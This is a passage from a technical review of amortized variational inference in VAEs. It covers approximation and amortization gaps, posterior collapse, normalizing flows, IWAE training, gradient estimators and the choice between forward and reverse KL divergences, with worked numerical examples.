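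### Evidence from image models

Cremer and colleagues tested whether decoders adapt to their encoders by fitting both variational families to each trained model. On handwritten digits, the best independent Gaussians reached an ELBO of −91.23 nats on the model trained with independent Gaussians, but only −113.54 on the model trained with the flexible family. The best flexible distributions reached −90.38 on the latter model. The table gives the corresponding approximation gaps for all three image datasets.

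| Images | Family used in training | Estimated log p(x) | Gap with best Gaussians (nats) | Gap with best flexible distributions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent Gaussian | −89.80 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Flexible | −88.94 | 24.60 | 1.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent Gaussian | −97.47 | 3.06 | 1.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | −97.41 | 35.05 | 1.69 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Independent Gaussian | −816.90 | 14.75 | 3.29 |
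| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | −820.56 | 41.06 | 1.60 |

Independent Gaussians would have a gap of 24.60 nats if the 50 latent variables came in 25 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.93. The two clothing models fit the data almost equally well, but independent Gaussians approximate one model's posterior well and the other's badly. An incomplete search for the best Gaussians may exaggerate the largest gaps, but probably not enough to change the pattern.

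In the 2018 comparison of the two gaps, the approximation gap was often the smaller one, partly because training had already adapted the decoder so that its posteriors suit the variational family. The result therefore does not show that independent Gaussians are adequate for a model that was not trained with them.

The early stage of training also matters. Without warm-up, the best Gaussians came within 1.8 nats of the best flexible distributions on both digits and clothing, even for models trained with the flexible family. With warm-up, the difference was 23 nats on digits and 33 on clothing. This means that without warm-up the decoder learned nearly Gaussian posteriors, although its encoder could have handled more complex ones.

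Cremer and colleagues then varied the size of the decoder on MNIST. With 0, 2 and 4 hidden layers, the approximation gap was 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats. They concluded that a more flexible decoder can better fit its posterior to the variational family. Another possible reason for the smaller gap is that a better decoder leaves less uncertainty about z, and narrow posteriors are often close to Gaussian whether or not the decoder has adapted.

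### Which models have no gap

Shekhovtsov, Schlesinger and Flach (2021), in *VAE Approximation Error*, worked out which models have no gap. In a common design for images, the decoder outputs a mean μ(z) for the pixels, the noise variance σ² is the same for every pixel, and the encoder returns independent Gaussians. The part of the log posterior that involves both x and z is x·μ(z)/σ². For the posterior to match the encoder's form for every x, this part can contain only terms in each z_j and z_j². The z_j² terms are also ruled out, because some values of x would make their coefficients positive and the posterior would grow without limit. So μ(z) must be linear, and the model's distribution over images must be a single Gaussian, which is too simple for photographs.

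Deeper networks don't enlarge this set of models. Unless the maximum-likelihood model is in the set, the KL term pulls training towards the set and away from the best fit. Shekhovtsov and colleagues confirmed experimentally that a general decoder trained on the ELBO is worse than the maximum-likelihood decoder. A replication, *[Re] VAE Approximation Error*, first trained the decoder and encoder separately, then trained them jointly on the ELBO, and found that reconstructions got worse.

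An important exception occurs as the noise approaches zero. The encoder and decoder can then become almost deterministic inverses of each other, and the gap can vanish even though the decoder is nonlinear. A small gap therefore doesn't imply a linear model, although Shekhovtsov and colleagues consider nearly deterministic solutions unnatural for a VAE. For discrete models whose posterior probabilities all stay above some minimum, they prove that a small enough gap implies that the model is close to the simple set.

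In *The Diffusion Encoder*, Premkumar and Lucioni (2026) give a small example of this adaptation. They generated data by drawing z from a standard normal distribution and adding noise to z². Their decoder was a cubic polynomial, so it could represent z² exactly. Since z and −z explain the data equally well, the true posterior has two peaks for large x. A VAE with a Gaussian encoder learned a mostly linear decoder instead of a quadratic one.

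Longer training may not solve the problem. *Failures of variational autoencoders and their effects on downstream tasks* identifies conditions under which the bad solutions are global optima of the ELBO. It also shows that using the ELBO to choose the noise variance or the number of latent variables gives biased results. Shekhovtsov and colleagues suggest that, for VAEs with binary latent variables, the tendency to learn simpler models may do no harm when there is little data, because the simpler models are useful in themselves and have outperformed more complex ones on OMNIGLOT.

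### Posterior collapse

In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the decoder ignores z and the encoder returns the prior for every x. Because x then carries no information about z, the true posterior also equals the prior, so the encoder matches it exactly and both gaps are zero. Collapse is most likely with a powerful decoder, such as one that generates an image pixel by pixel and uses the earlier pixels to predict the next. If such a decoder can model the data equally well without z, using z does not improve the likelihood and usually adds a gap.

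*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He et al., 2019) proposes that posterior collapse occurs because the encoder lags behind the true posterior. Early in training, the encoder's output contains little information about x, while the true posterior changes with every decoder update. The decoder learns to ignore z before the encoder catches up, and the true posterior moves to the prior. The paper's proposed remedy is to update the encoder many times for each decoder update.

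Shu and colleagues' results on gray-scale photographs of house numbers fit this explanation. With ordinary training, the KL divergence from the fitted posterior to the prior was only 0.40 nats. This divergence is an upper limit on the average information that z holds about an image. Refining each posterior with gradient steps before updating the decoder raised the KL to 45 nats and increased the log-likelihood by 128 nats. But on OMNIGLOT, the same refinement raised the KL only from 0.97 to 1.37 nats. The amortization gap was negligible there after warm-up, so a lagging encoder can't be the main reason the model used z so little.

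*The Usual Suspects?* (2019) attributes collapse at least partly to poor local optima in the training of deep autoencoders. One of its proofs first replaces the encoder with a separate mean and variance for each data point, then shows that the result holds without this simplification. The collapse the paper describes therefore does not require amortization.

Collapse can even be the maximum-likelihood solution. Suppose x = wz plus noise, the data have a variance of 1, and the analyst has fixed the noise variance at 1.5. The model's variance for x is w² + 1.5, which exceeds the data's variance for every w, so w = 0 maximizes the likelihood. The Gaussian family contains the exact posterior for every w, so neither gap causes this collapse. Better inference would help if a lagging encoder were the cause, but here the analyst has to change the noise variance.

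The variational family can also cause collapse. In a VAE that assigns short binary codes to text documents, Shekhovtsov and colleagues show that the gap can be zero only if the posterior collapses completely. They correct the encoder so that a larger set of models can have no gap.

### A small gap and a wrong posterior

The inference gap measures how far the approximate posterior is from the model's own posterior. If the model has adapted to the inference network, this gap can be small even when the model's posterior doesn't match the process that actually generated the data.

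Suppose that in the true model, z is an object's velocity along a track, with a standard normal distribution, and x is a precise measurement of z². If x is 4, the velocity is about 2 or about −2, with equal probability. A second model has x = g(z) plus the same noise, where g is the increasing function that gives g(z) the same distribution as z². Both models give every measurement the same probability. With very little noise, the average variational gap for a Gaussian is close to log 2, or 0.69 nats, under the true model and close to zero under the second. The ELBO is therefore higher for the second model, even though under that model the velocity is near 1.69 when x is 4 and is almost certainly not negative.

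Measuring x more often can't expose the mistake, because the two models make identical predictions about x. BDMC and Domke's check can't expose it either, since they simulate their data from the model under test. To find it, the analyst needs outside information about z, such as some directly measured velocities.

Maximum likelihood wouldn't identify the right model either, since it ranks the two models equally. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) point out that unregularized maximum likelihood can't recover the process behind the data, and argue that the ELBO's additional preference can help a VAE learn useful latent variables. This preference helps when the real causes have the structure that the ELBO rewards, which they don't in the velocity example.

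A fixed model can't adapt to a weak inference network. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) notes that optimizing the ELBO with a fixed model amounts to minimizing the gap, whereas learning the model at the same time makes errors hard to diagnose. If the clinic fixes the correct model of the rash, its network will still return a poor answer, treating one disease as certain and giving the other a 10% probability. But the model's posterior stays at 53% for each disease, so the clinic can measure the network's error against it and correct the answer. A fixed model can still be wrong because its builders made a mistake, but training the network can't make the model worse.

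## More flexible variational families

The direct way to reduce an approximation gap is to use a richer variational family. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016) point out in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* that, to train on the ELBO, the network must be able to draw z from q quickly and compute log q at each draw. Both are easy with independent Gaussians, but richer families usually make at least one of them harder.

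### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow draws u from a simple distribution q₀, such as an independent Gaussian, and applies an invertible, differentiable function T to get z = T(u). The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the result:

log q(z) = log q₀(u) − log |det J(u)|, where u = T⁻¹(z).

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of T. Its determinant measures how much T stretches volume near u, so the density halves where T doubles the volume.

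For a general function of D variables, computing the determinant takes on the order of D³ operations. If the matrix is triangular, the determinant is just the product of the D diagonal entries. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, get a triangular matrix from what they call a coupling layer. It splits the variables into two parts, a and b, and changes only b:

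a′ = a

b′ = b × exp(s(a)) + t(a)

The multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, and s and t are neural networks. The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s(a). The inverse of the layer subtracts t(a′) from b′ and multiplies the result by exp(−s(a′)). This doesn't require inverting s or t, so they can be as complex as the designer likes. The next layer swaps the roles of a and b so that every variable is changed.

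For the Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.8, one coupling layer can reduce the approximation gap from 0.51 nats, the gap left by the best independent Gaussian, to zero. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, t(a) = 0.8a, and s is the constant log 0.6, then b′ = 0.6b + 0.8a has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with a. A curved t would bend the distribution, and an s that varies with a would make its width vary. In Cremer and colleagues' plots of a VAE with two latent variables, a flow could also fit the posterior with two peaks.

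In principle, flows can represent almost any continuous posterior. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) shows this by construction. Replacing each coordinate of z with its percentile, given the coordinates before it, produces a variable that is uniform on a cube. Mapping u to the cube in the same way and then inverting the map for z turns u into z. The argument assumes that the density is positive everywhere and that the conditional probabilities are smooth. It proves that a suitable T exists, but a particular stack of coupling layers may not be able to represent it.

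### Inverse autoregressive flow

The flows that Rezende and Mohamed brought into variational inference in 2015 passed each step through a single hidden unit, so they needed long chains to capture dependence among many variables. Kingma and colleagues designed inverse autoregressive flow (IAF) for larger latent spaces. The encoder supplies a starting value z₀ and some extra features of x. Each step then computes

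z_t = μ_t + σ_t × z_{t−1},

where a network outputs μ_t and σ_t. For coordinate i, these outputs may depend on the features and on coordinates 1 to i − 1 of z_{t−1}, but not on later ones. The matrix of derivatives is therefore triangular, with σ_t on the diagonal, and each step lowers log q by the sum of the log σ_t values. All coordinates can be computed in parallel. A coupling layer is a special case in which the first half of the coordinates stay fixed and the rest depend only on that half.

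IAF quickly computes the density of its own draws, which is all the ELBO requires. To compute the density of a value of z from elsewhere, it has to recover the coordinates of u one at a time. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) reports that this takes D passes for a D-dimensional z, compared with one for coupling layers. Domke's check requires the density at simulated values of z, so it would take 50 passes per value in a model with 50 latent variables.

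On handwritten digits, Kingma and colleagues compared independent Gaussians with IAF in a VAE with 32 latent variables. The ELBO was −84.08 nats with the Gaussians, −82.02 with a small IAF, and −80.80 with eight IAF steps that used much wider networks. Between the Gaussians and the eight-step IAF, the estimate of log p(x) rose from −81.08 to −79.10. So of the 3.28-nat gain in the ELBO, 1.98 came from a better model and 1.30 from a smaller inference gap. They did not refit q for each image, so their results don't show how much of the 1.30 was approximation gap.

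### Auxiliary variables

Another way to make q more flexible is to add a random variable v that is not in the generative model. The network draws v, then draws z from a distribution that depends on v. Averaging over v can give q(z|x) a complicated shape even if z is Gaussian for each v, but this average, and therefore log q(z|x), is usually intractable.

The usual solution is to train a reverse model, r(v|x,z), that guesses v from z. The training objective becomes

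E_q[log p(x,z) + log r(v|x,z) − log q(z,v|x)].

Writing q(z,v|x) as q(z|x) q(v|z,x) shows that this equals

ELBO[q(z|x)] − E_q[KL(q(v|z,x)||r(v|x,z))].

The second term comes from the extra variable and makes the bound looser than the ordinary ELBO of the same q(z|x) unless the reverse model is exactly right.

The extra KL term can cancel the whole benefit of adding v. In the earlier example, the posterior had equal peaks at −5 and 5 (each with a standard deviation of 1), and a single Gaussian left a gap of 0.69 nats. If v is a coin flip that selects a peak, q(z|x) can match this posterior exactly. But if the reverse model ignores z and always gives each peak a probability of 1/2, the extra KL is 0.69 nats, because z identifies the selected peak almost perfectly. The bound is then no better than with a single Gaussian. A reverse model that gives the right-hand peak a probability of 1/(1 +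 e^(−10z)) removes the extra term.

The "flexible" family in the 2018 image study combined coupling layers with an auxiliary variable, so its approximation gaps of 1.4 to 1.7 nats include the extra KL term from the auxiliary variable.

### Families built from Markov chains

The steps of a Markov chain can also serve as a variational family. The network proposes a starting value of z, and a fixed number of MCMC steps move it toward the posterior. Hamiltonian variational inference treats z as the position of a particle and an auxiliary variable as its momentum, with forces determined by the posterior. Each step needs a gradient through the decoder. Kingma and colleagues note that enough small steps could bring the approximation arbitrarily close to the posterior, but that the method takes a lot of computation.

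The method also needs a reverse model, because the intermediate values of z are auxiliary variables. Suppose the posterior is a standard normal distribution and the network starts from a Gaussian with the right standard deviation but a mean of 2, which gives a gap of 2 nats. Each move multiplies z by 0.9 and adds noise with a variance of 0.19, which leaves the posterior unchanged. After ten moves the mean is 0.70 and the gap is 0.24 nats. But if the reverse model uses the same moves in the opposite direction, the bound remains exactly 2 nats below log p(x), so the training objective does not reflect the improvement in the samples. A reverse model trained on the sequences of z that the chain produces could bring the bound most of the way to 0.24 nats below log p(x).

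### Diffusion and flow matching

Chen describes a diffusion model as a deep latent variable model whose likelihood is an integral over the values at every denoising step. When a diffusion model represents the posterior, the same integral makes log q(z|x) intractable. The intermediate values are again auxiliary variables, so an ELBO for the whole path includes the extra KL term.

*Diffusion Bridge Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies this to models that stack several random functions. Their posteriors can have many peaks, and independent Gaussians are often too restrictive. A 2024 method sampled from the posterior by running a learned diffusion, trained on an ELBO. The 2025 method adds amortization through a network that uses the observations to choose where the diffusion starts. The aim is to reduce computation and improve accuracy.

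Flow matching uses a deterministic path instead of random steps. A network learns a velocity for each position and time, and following these velocities turns noise into a posterior sample. Because the path is invertible, a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula gives the density without a reverse model. However, each draw requires evaluating the network many times. Training usually fits the velocities to simulated pairs of z and x, so the method is better suited to scientists who already have a simulator than to those who are learning the model at the same time.

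### Training on the IWAE bound

The IWAE bound approaches log p(x) as the number of draws K grows, even if q is a poor fit. Training on it therefore constrains the decoder less to suit the encoder. Burda and colleagues' plots showed more complex posteriors in models trained this way. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) connects the bound to auxiliary-variable methods. Each training step evaluates the decoder K times per observation.

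The resulting network is meant to be used with reweighting. With very many draws, the best q is the one whose importance weights vary least. For the posterior with a correlation of 0.8, the best independent Gaussian by this criterion has standard deviations of 1.17, compared with 0.6 for the one with the highest ELBO and 1 for the true posterior. Its inference gap is 1.98 nats, almost four times the 0.51 nats of the Gaussian with the highest ELBO, so skipping the reweighting at query time gives a worse answer by this measure than ordinary training would have given.

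In *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018) identified a second problem, which is that the noisy gradient estimates used to train the encoder become less reliable as K grows. They measured reliability by the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average estimate divided by its standard deviation. As K grows, the bound depends less on q, so the encoder's average gradient shrinks as 1/K, while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√K. The encoder's signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K. The decoder's ratio eventually rises as √K because its gradient doesn't vanish.

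Suppose the posterior is standard normal and the network returns a Gaussian with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. With one draw, the gradient estimate points toward the correct mean 69% of the time. With K = 100 draws, it does so about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The average of 100 single-draw ELBO gradients would point toward the correct mean almost every time.

Rainforth and colleagues saw the effect on handwritten digits, using 64 draws per image. Training on the IWAE bound gave a better model than training on the ordinary ELBO, with an estimated log p(x) on test images of −84.52 nats, compared with −86.21 for the ordinary VAE. But the 64-draw bound fell below each model's estimate by 1.59 nats for the IWAE and 0.47 for the VAE. They caution that the VAE may have learned a simpler model, for which inference is easier.

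They proposed three alternatives. One splits the draws into groups and averages the groups' bounds, and another mixes the IWAE bound with the ELBO. The third trains the decoder on the full IWAE bound and the encoder on the grouped one. With four groups of 16, the third method reached a 64-draw bound of −85.68 nats, compared with −86.11 for the IWAE, even though the IWAE had trained directly on that bound. The two methods' estimates of log p(x) were about the same.

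### Better gradient estimates

Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, traced the fading signal to the estimator and not to the bound itself. Changing the encoder's parameters φ affects a weight in two ways: it moves the draw z, and it changes the density that q assigns to any given z. The second effect adds much of the noise. Earlier work had suggested leaving it out, but Tucker and colleagues showed that this biases the gradient when K is more than 1. They instead rewrote it in terms of movements of z, which gives the estimator

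Σ_i (w_i / Σ_j w_j)² × (∂ log w_i / ∂z_i) × (∂z_i / ∂φ).

The new estimator's signal-to-noise ratio grows as √K, and its noise disappears when q equals the posterior. In the example with a mean of 0.5, every estimate points in the right direction for any K. The estimator also improved results on digits and OMNIGLOT characters. *Generalized Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators* (2021) extends the idea to other objectives, and *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) applies it to deep Gaussian processes.

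Tucker and colleagues analyzed the large-K case informally. Daudel and Roueff (2024), in *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, gave a proof with explicit conditions. They also studied a bound that raises each weight to the power 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1. For α above 0, even the standard estimator's signal grows with K, because the limiting bound still depends on q, but this limit generally lies below log p(x). They warn that their large-K results may hold only for very large K when q is far from the posterior.

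All of this assumes that z can vary smoothly, which rules out discrete variables such as the presence of a disease. Discrete variables can be handled with a score-function estimator, which multiplies the gradient of log q by a measure of how much each draw improved the bound. The standard measure is the change in the bound when a draw's weight is replaced with an average of the other weights. Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, proved that with this measure the signal-to-noise ratio also falls as K grows. Replacing the weight with zero instead makes the ratio grow as √K, but some noise remains even when q is exactly right. They derived new estimators that keep the √K growth and have no noise when q is exactly right.

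### Weak encoders on a fixed decoder

Any of these methods can raise the ELBO for a reason other than a better-fitting family. Cremer and colleagues showed this by training a VAE on handwritten digits, then discarding its encoder and fixing its decoder so that the true posteriors stayed the same. They then trained three new encoders with no hidden layers, which can compute only linear functions of the image. One returned independent Gaussians, one added a flow of coupling layers, and one combined the flow with an auxiliary variable.

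| Variational family | ELBO (nats) | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | −129.83 | 1.91 | 43.22 |
| Flow with auxiliary variable | −98.58 | 0.78 | 13.10 |
| Flow | −97.99 | 0.43 | 12.86 |

The flow raised the ELBO by 31.84 nats, of which 30.36 (95%) came from reducing the amortization gap and 1.48 from reducing the approximation gap.

A flow can do this because its networks add computation between the encoder and the final z. Suppose a model has two latent variables whose posterior is always an independent Gaussian with standard deviations of 0.1 and means of x and x². The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, equally often. A linear encoder gets the first mean right, but its best output for the second is again a constant 2/3, which leaves an average gap of 11.1 nats. Adding a coupling layer practically closes this gap if the layer shifts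 the second variable by t(a), where a is the first variable and t rises steeply from 0 to 1 as |a| passes 0.5. The Gaussian family already contained every posterior, so the gain came from the nonlinear function that the flow added to the linear encoder, not from a more flexible family.

When a richer family gives a higher ELBO, the extra parameters may have helped mainly by improving amortization. Refitting q for each observation with both families, while keeping the decoder fixed, would test this. Kingma and colleagues' widest flows had 1,920 hidden units per layer, so their 1.30-nat reduction in the inference gap could have come from either the more flexible family or better amortization.

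The size of the effect in the experiment reflects the deliberately weak encoders that Cremer and colleagues used. With their larger encoders, the model trained with the flexible family had a smaller amortization gap than the Gaussian one on digits (0.75 nats against 1.11) but a larger one on clothing (3.76 against 3.09). This comparison isolates the effect of the family less well because the models also had different decoders.

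### Limits of flexibility

Training may not find the best member of a richer family. In the fixed-decoder experiment, the flow's encoder was 12.86 nats short of the best flow for each image. Per-instance optimization can also fall short. On one digit model, trained without warm-up, Cremer and colleagues' search reached an average ELBO of −90.84 nats with independent Gaussians and only −90.96 with the flexible family. The flexible family can reproduce any independent Gaussian by leaving its draws unchanged, so the search must have missed that family's best members.

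Flexibility also doesn't ensure good answers for new inputs. In the example with means of x and x², if the network gets a new input of 0.5, the first variable falls on either side of the threshold about equally often, so the flow returns two peaks for the second variable, near 0 and 1. The correct posterior has a single peak at 0.25. The flow's gap is about 16 nats, compared with 8.7 for the linear encoder, which did much worse on the training data.

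## Which divergence the inference network is trained on

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because, in practice, the variational family and inference network aren't flexible enough to match the true posterior exactly, and the two divergences lead to different approximations. If the family and network were flexible enough, either divergence would lead to the true posterior. The ELBO uses the reverse KL, but several other training methods don't.

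### Two peaks and one Gaussian

Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means of −3 and 3 and variances of 1, and the network can return only one Gaussian. Minimizing the reverse KL places that Gaussian on one of the peaks. Minimizing the forward KL gives it the posterior's mean and variance, 0 and 10.

| Gaussian returned | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
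| Mean 3, variance 1 | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The reverse KL averages over draws from q, so it penalizes a missed peak only slightly, whereas the forward KL averages over the posterior and penalizes a missed peak heavily. As *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains, the forward KL penalizes misplaced mass only weakly, because the only penalty comes from having less mass left for the right places. A network that puts 10% of its probability on impossible values but is otherwise exact has a forward KL of only 0.11 nats but an infinite reverse KL.

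Which error matters depends on how the approximation is used. If someone needs one plausible value of z, such as one way to fill in the missing part of a photograph, the narrow Gaussian works well, whereas the wide one puts 25% of its mass between −1 and 1, where the posterior has 2%. If someone needs the probability that z is negative, the wide Gaussian gives the correct 50% and the narrow one gives 0.1%. The wide one can still be badly wrong about rarer events. It gives a 2.9% probability that z exceeds 6, when the true probability is 0.07%.

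The wide Gaussian is also a better proposal for importance sampling, because reweighting can't make up for regions where the proposal produced no draws. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the forward KL.

The choice of divergence also affects how to interpret an amortization gap. Cremer and colleagues' formula uses the reverse KL, so a network that returns the wide Gaussian has a gap of 0.25 nats even if it was trained on the forward KL and reached that objective's exact optimum.

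### Training on simulated pairs

For a fixed model, minimizing the reverse KL is the same as maximizing the ELBO. Doing so requires draws from q and a formula for the joint density p(z,x), but it works for any x.

The forward KL seems harder, because it averages over the posterior, and the analyst has no posterior samples. Averaging over observations as well solves the problem. As in bidirectional Monte Carlo, drawing z from the prior and then simulating x yields one exact posterior sample for that x, so

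E_p(x)[KL(p||q)] = E_p(z,x)[−log q(z|x)] − constant.

The first term on the right is the loss. Training consists of simulating many pairs and raising the probability that the network gives to each true z, a method called neural posterior estimation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this method depends on amortization, because one sample per observation would be far too few to fit a separate posterior to each, but a shared network can combine the samples.

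The constant is the average entropy of the true posterior, which is usually unknown. For positive tests at the clinic, the doctor who puts the chance of illness at 30% has an average loss of 0.487 nats, and a doctor who reported the true posterior would have 0.429. The difference of 0.058 nats is the forward KL, which can't be computed from the loss alone.

According to Zammit-Mangion and colleagues, an advantage of this method is that it needs only a simulator. One drawback, according to *GenSBI* (2026), is that the user can't change the prior without retraining the network. If the disease spreads from 1% to 10% of the clinic's patients, a positive test should imply a 67% chance of illness, but the old network will still return 15%. A network trained on the reverse KL would make the same mistake, since the prior is part of its objective too.

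The wake-sleep algorithm used the same loss in 1995 while also learning the generative model. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) describes its two phases. In the wake phase, the inference network draws z for a real observation x, and the generative model learns to give that pair a higher probability. In the sleep phase, the generative model samples a pair, and the inference network learns to recover z from x. The wake phase raises the ELBO, which is a tighter bound when the inference network has a lower reverse KL, but the sleep phase trains that network to minimize the forward KL.

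### Reweighted wake-sleep

Early in training, the generative model's samples may look nothing like real data, so the sleep phase trains the network on the wrong inputs. Bornschein and Bengio's alternative is to minimize the forward KL on real observations, using importance weights in place of exact posterior samples:

1. Draw K values of z from the network for a real x.
2. Give each the weight p(z,x)/q(z|x), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
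3. Adjust the network to raise the weighted sum of log q(z|x) over the K draws.

The rescaling introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows. For a positive test at the clinic, the 30% doctor's weighted draws give illness an average probability of 21.5% with two draws and 16.3% with ten, compared with the correct 15.4%. With one draw, the rescaled weight is always 1, so the update reinforces whatever the network drew.

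The method uses the same weights to update the generative model. For a model with 200 binary latent variables, the estimated log-likelihood was −116.3 nats with wake-sleep and −103.1 with the reweighted version. It rose to −95.0 with an inference network that could represent dependence between the latent variables. Five or ten draws were enough for good results.

Le and colleagues found that the better version depends on which bias is larger. In one experiment, the network had to infer the grammatical structure of a sentence. The structures it drew rarely matched the sentence, so the importance weights were nearly useless and the sleep phase worked better. In another, a model learned how common each of 20 clusters was. The sleep phase did worse when training started from frequencies far from the true ones, and better when it started from equal frequencies, which were closer.

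The bad starting point also caused a failure that training couldn't undo. With the sleep phase, the model stopped generating ten of the clusters, so the inference network never learned to propose them for real data. The reweighted version also lost some clusters when it used only two draws, but taking 20% of the draws from a uniform distribution fixed this. Adding draws improved the inference networks in both versions, whereas with standard IWAE gradients the encoder's training signal weakens as draws are added. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) pursues the same objective with sequential Monte Carlo.

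### Between the two directions

Alpha-divergences form a family that connects the two KLs. One common definition is

D_α = [1 − Σ_z p(z|x)^α q(z|x)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

D_α approaches the reverse KL as α goes to 0 and the forward KL as α goes to 1. At α = ½ it is symmetric in p and q. In the two-peak example, D_½ is 1.16 for the narrow Gaussian and 0.57 for the wide one, so by α = ½ the wide Gaussian, which covers both peaks, has already become the better fit.

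For α between 0 and 1, the sum in the formula equals the average of w^α over draws from q, divided by p(x)^α, where w is the importance weight. With a fixed model, the analyst can therefore minimize D_α by raising the average of w^α. This uses the same quantities as minimizing the reverse KL. A larger α makes the average noisier, because a few large weights increasingly dominate it. The bound that Daudel and Roueff studied also averages powers of the weights.

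### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object in steps, for example by adding words to a text or edges to a graph. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given reward. If the reward is p(z,x), the target distribution is the posterior.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a widely used loss for this. If only one sequence of steps leads to each object, as when a network writes a text from left to right, the loss for a given z is

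[log C + log q(z|x) − log p(z,x)]²,

where C is a learned estimate of p(x). The loss is zero for every z only if q is the posterior and C is exactly p(x). With the correct C, the 30% doctor has a loss of 0.45 for "ill" and 0.04 for "healthy". If several sequences lead to the same object, the loss needs an extra distribution that guesses the sequence from the object, much like the reverse model in auxiliary-variable methods.

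*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) showed how trajectory balance relates to the ELBO. The gradient of the loss is twice the quantity in brackets times the gradient of log q. The gradient of log q averages to zero over draws from q, so the constant log C drops out of the average, leaving exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL. Trajectory balance on the network's own draws is therefore ordinary variational inference, with log C reducing the noise in the gradient.

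With this loss, z doesn't have to come from q. The loss has its minimum at the posterior wherever the draws come from, as long as they cover every possible z, so training can use exploratory draws without importance weights. In the two-peak example, a network stuck on the right-hand peak has a loss of about 0.5 for a draw at 3 and about 300 for a draw at −3, which the network would almost never generate.

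Whitammer and colleagues tested this on the posterior over causal graphs given 100 observations. With five variables there are about 29,000 possible graphs, so the posterior can be computed exactly. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and zero for a perfect match. Trajectory balance with exploration had an error of 0.0005. With only the network's own draws, its error was 0.277, about the same as reverse KL training (0.306). Adding exploration to reverse KL training required importance weights, whose noise raised the error to 0.656. Each network was trained for a single dataset, so these errors reflect the difficulty of finding the posterior's peaks, not of generalizing across inputs.

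Later work has narrowed the contrast. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) developed less noisy gradient estimates for the forward KL, reverse KL and related divergences, and found that minimizing these directly often made training converge faster than the alternatives. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) derives bounds on the KL from the trajectory-balance loss, but these are often impractical because they depend on the largest error over all possible sequences of steps.

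### Which inputs the average covers

Each of these objectives averages over observations, and someone has to choose the distribution those observations come from. This choice is largely separate from the direction of the KL:

| | Real observations | Simulated observations |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Ordinary VAE training | Reverse sleep, proposed by Zhang and colleagues |
| Forward KL | Reweighted wake-sleep | Neural posterior estimation; the sleep phase |

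Unless a network has enough capacity to be accurate on all inputs, it is most accurate where the average puts the most weight. The earlier linear encoder, for example, had to output the square of its input for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. When the three inputs are equally common, its best output is a constant 2/3, and the amortization gap is 0.62 nats at 0 and 0.15 nats at −1 and 1. If 90% of the training inputs are 0 and the rest are split equally between −1 and 1, the best constant is 0.1. The gap then falls to 0.01 nats at 0 and rises to 1.13 nats at −1 and 1. Bornschein and Bengio give the same reason for training near real observations, which is that the network's capacity matters most there.

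The trainer can also choose inputs during training, for instance to concentrate on questions that users are likely to ask or that the network answers badly. The reverse KL and trajectory balance allow any x for which the joint density is available, but the forward KL also needs a posterior sample for each x. Simulated pairs can safely be selected by x, since z is still a posterior sample for each x that remains. Selecting them by z changes the prior, so the network learns the wrong posterior. If the clinic balances its training set so that half the simulated patients are ill, the network will learn that a positive test means a 95% chance of illness instead of 15%.

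### Comparisons on networks that read a dataset

Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two KLs in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*. Their networks take a whole dataset as input and return a posterior over a model's parameters, such as regression coefficients. The nonlinear models were small neural networks, whose parameters were their weights. To score a posterior, they drew parameters from it, used each draw to predict new data, and averaged the errors. The table shows the results for a Transformer that returns an independent Gaussian for each parameter.

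| Task | Draws from the prior | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 inputs (squared error) | 202.6 | 45.9 | 28.7 |
| Nonlinear regression, 1 input (squared error) | 65.9 | 49.7 | 0.42 |
| Nonlinear regression, 25 inputs (squared error) | 831.6 | 680.9 | 102.3 |
| Nonlinear classification, 2 inputs (accuracy) | 50.3% | 59.6% | 92.6% |

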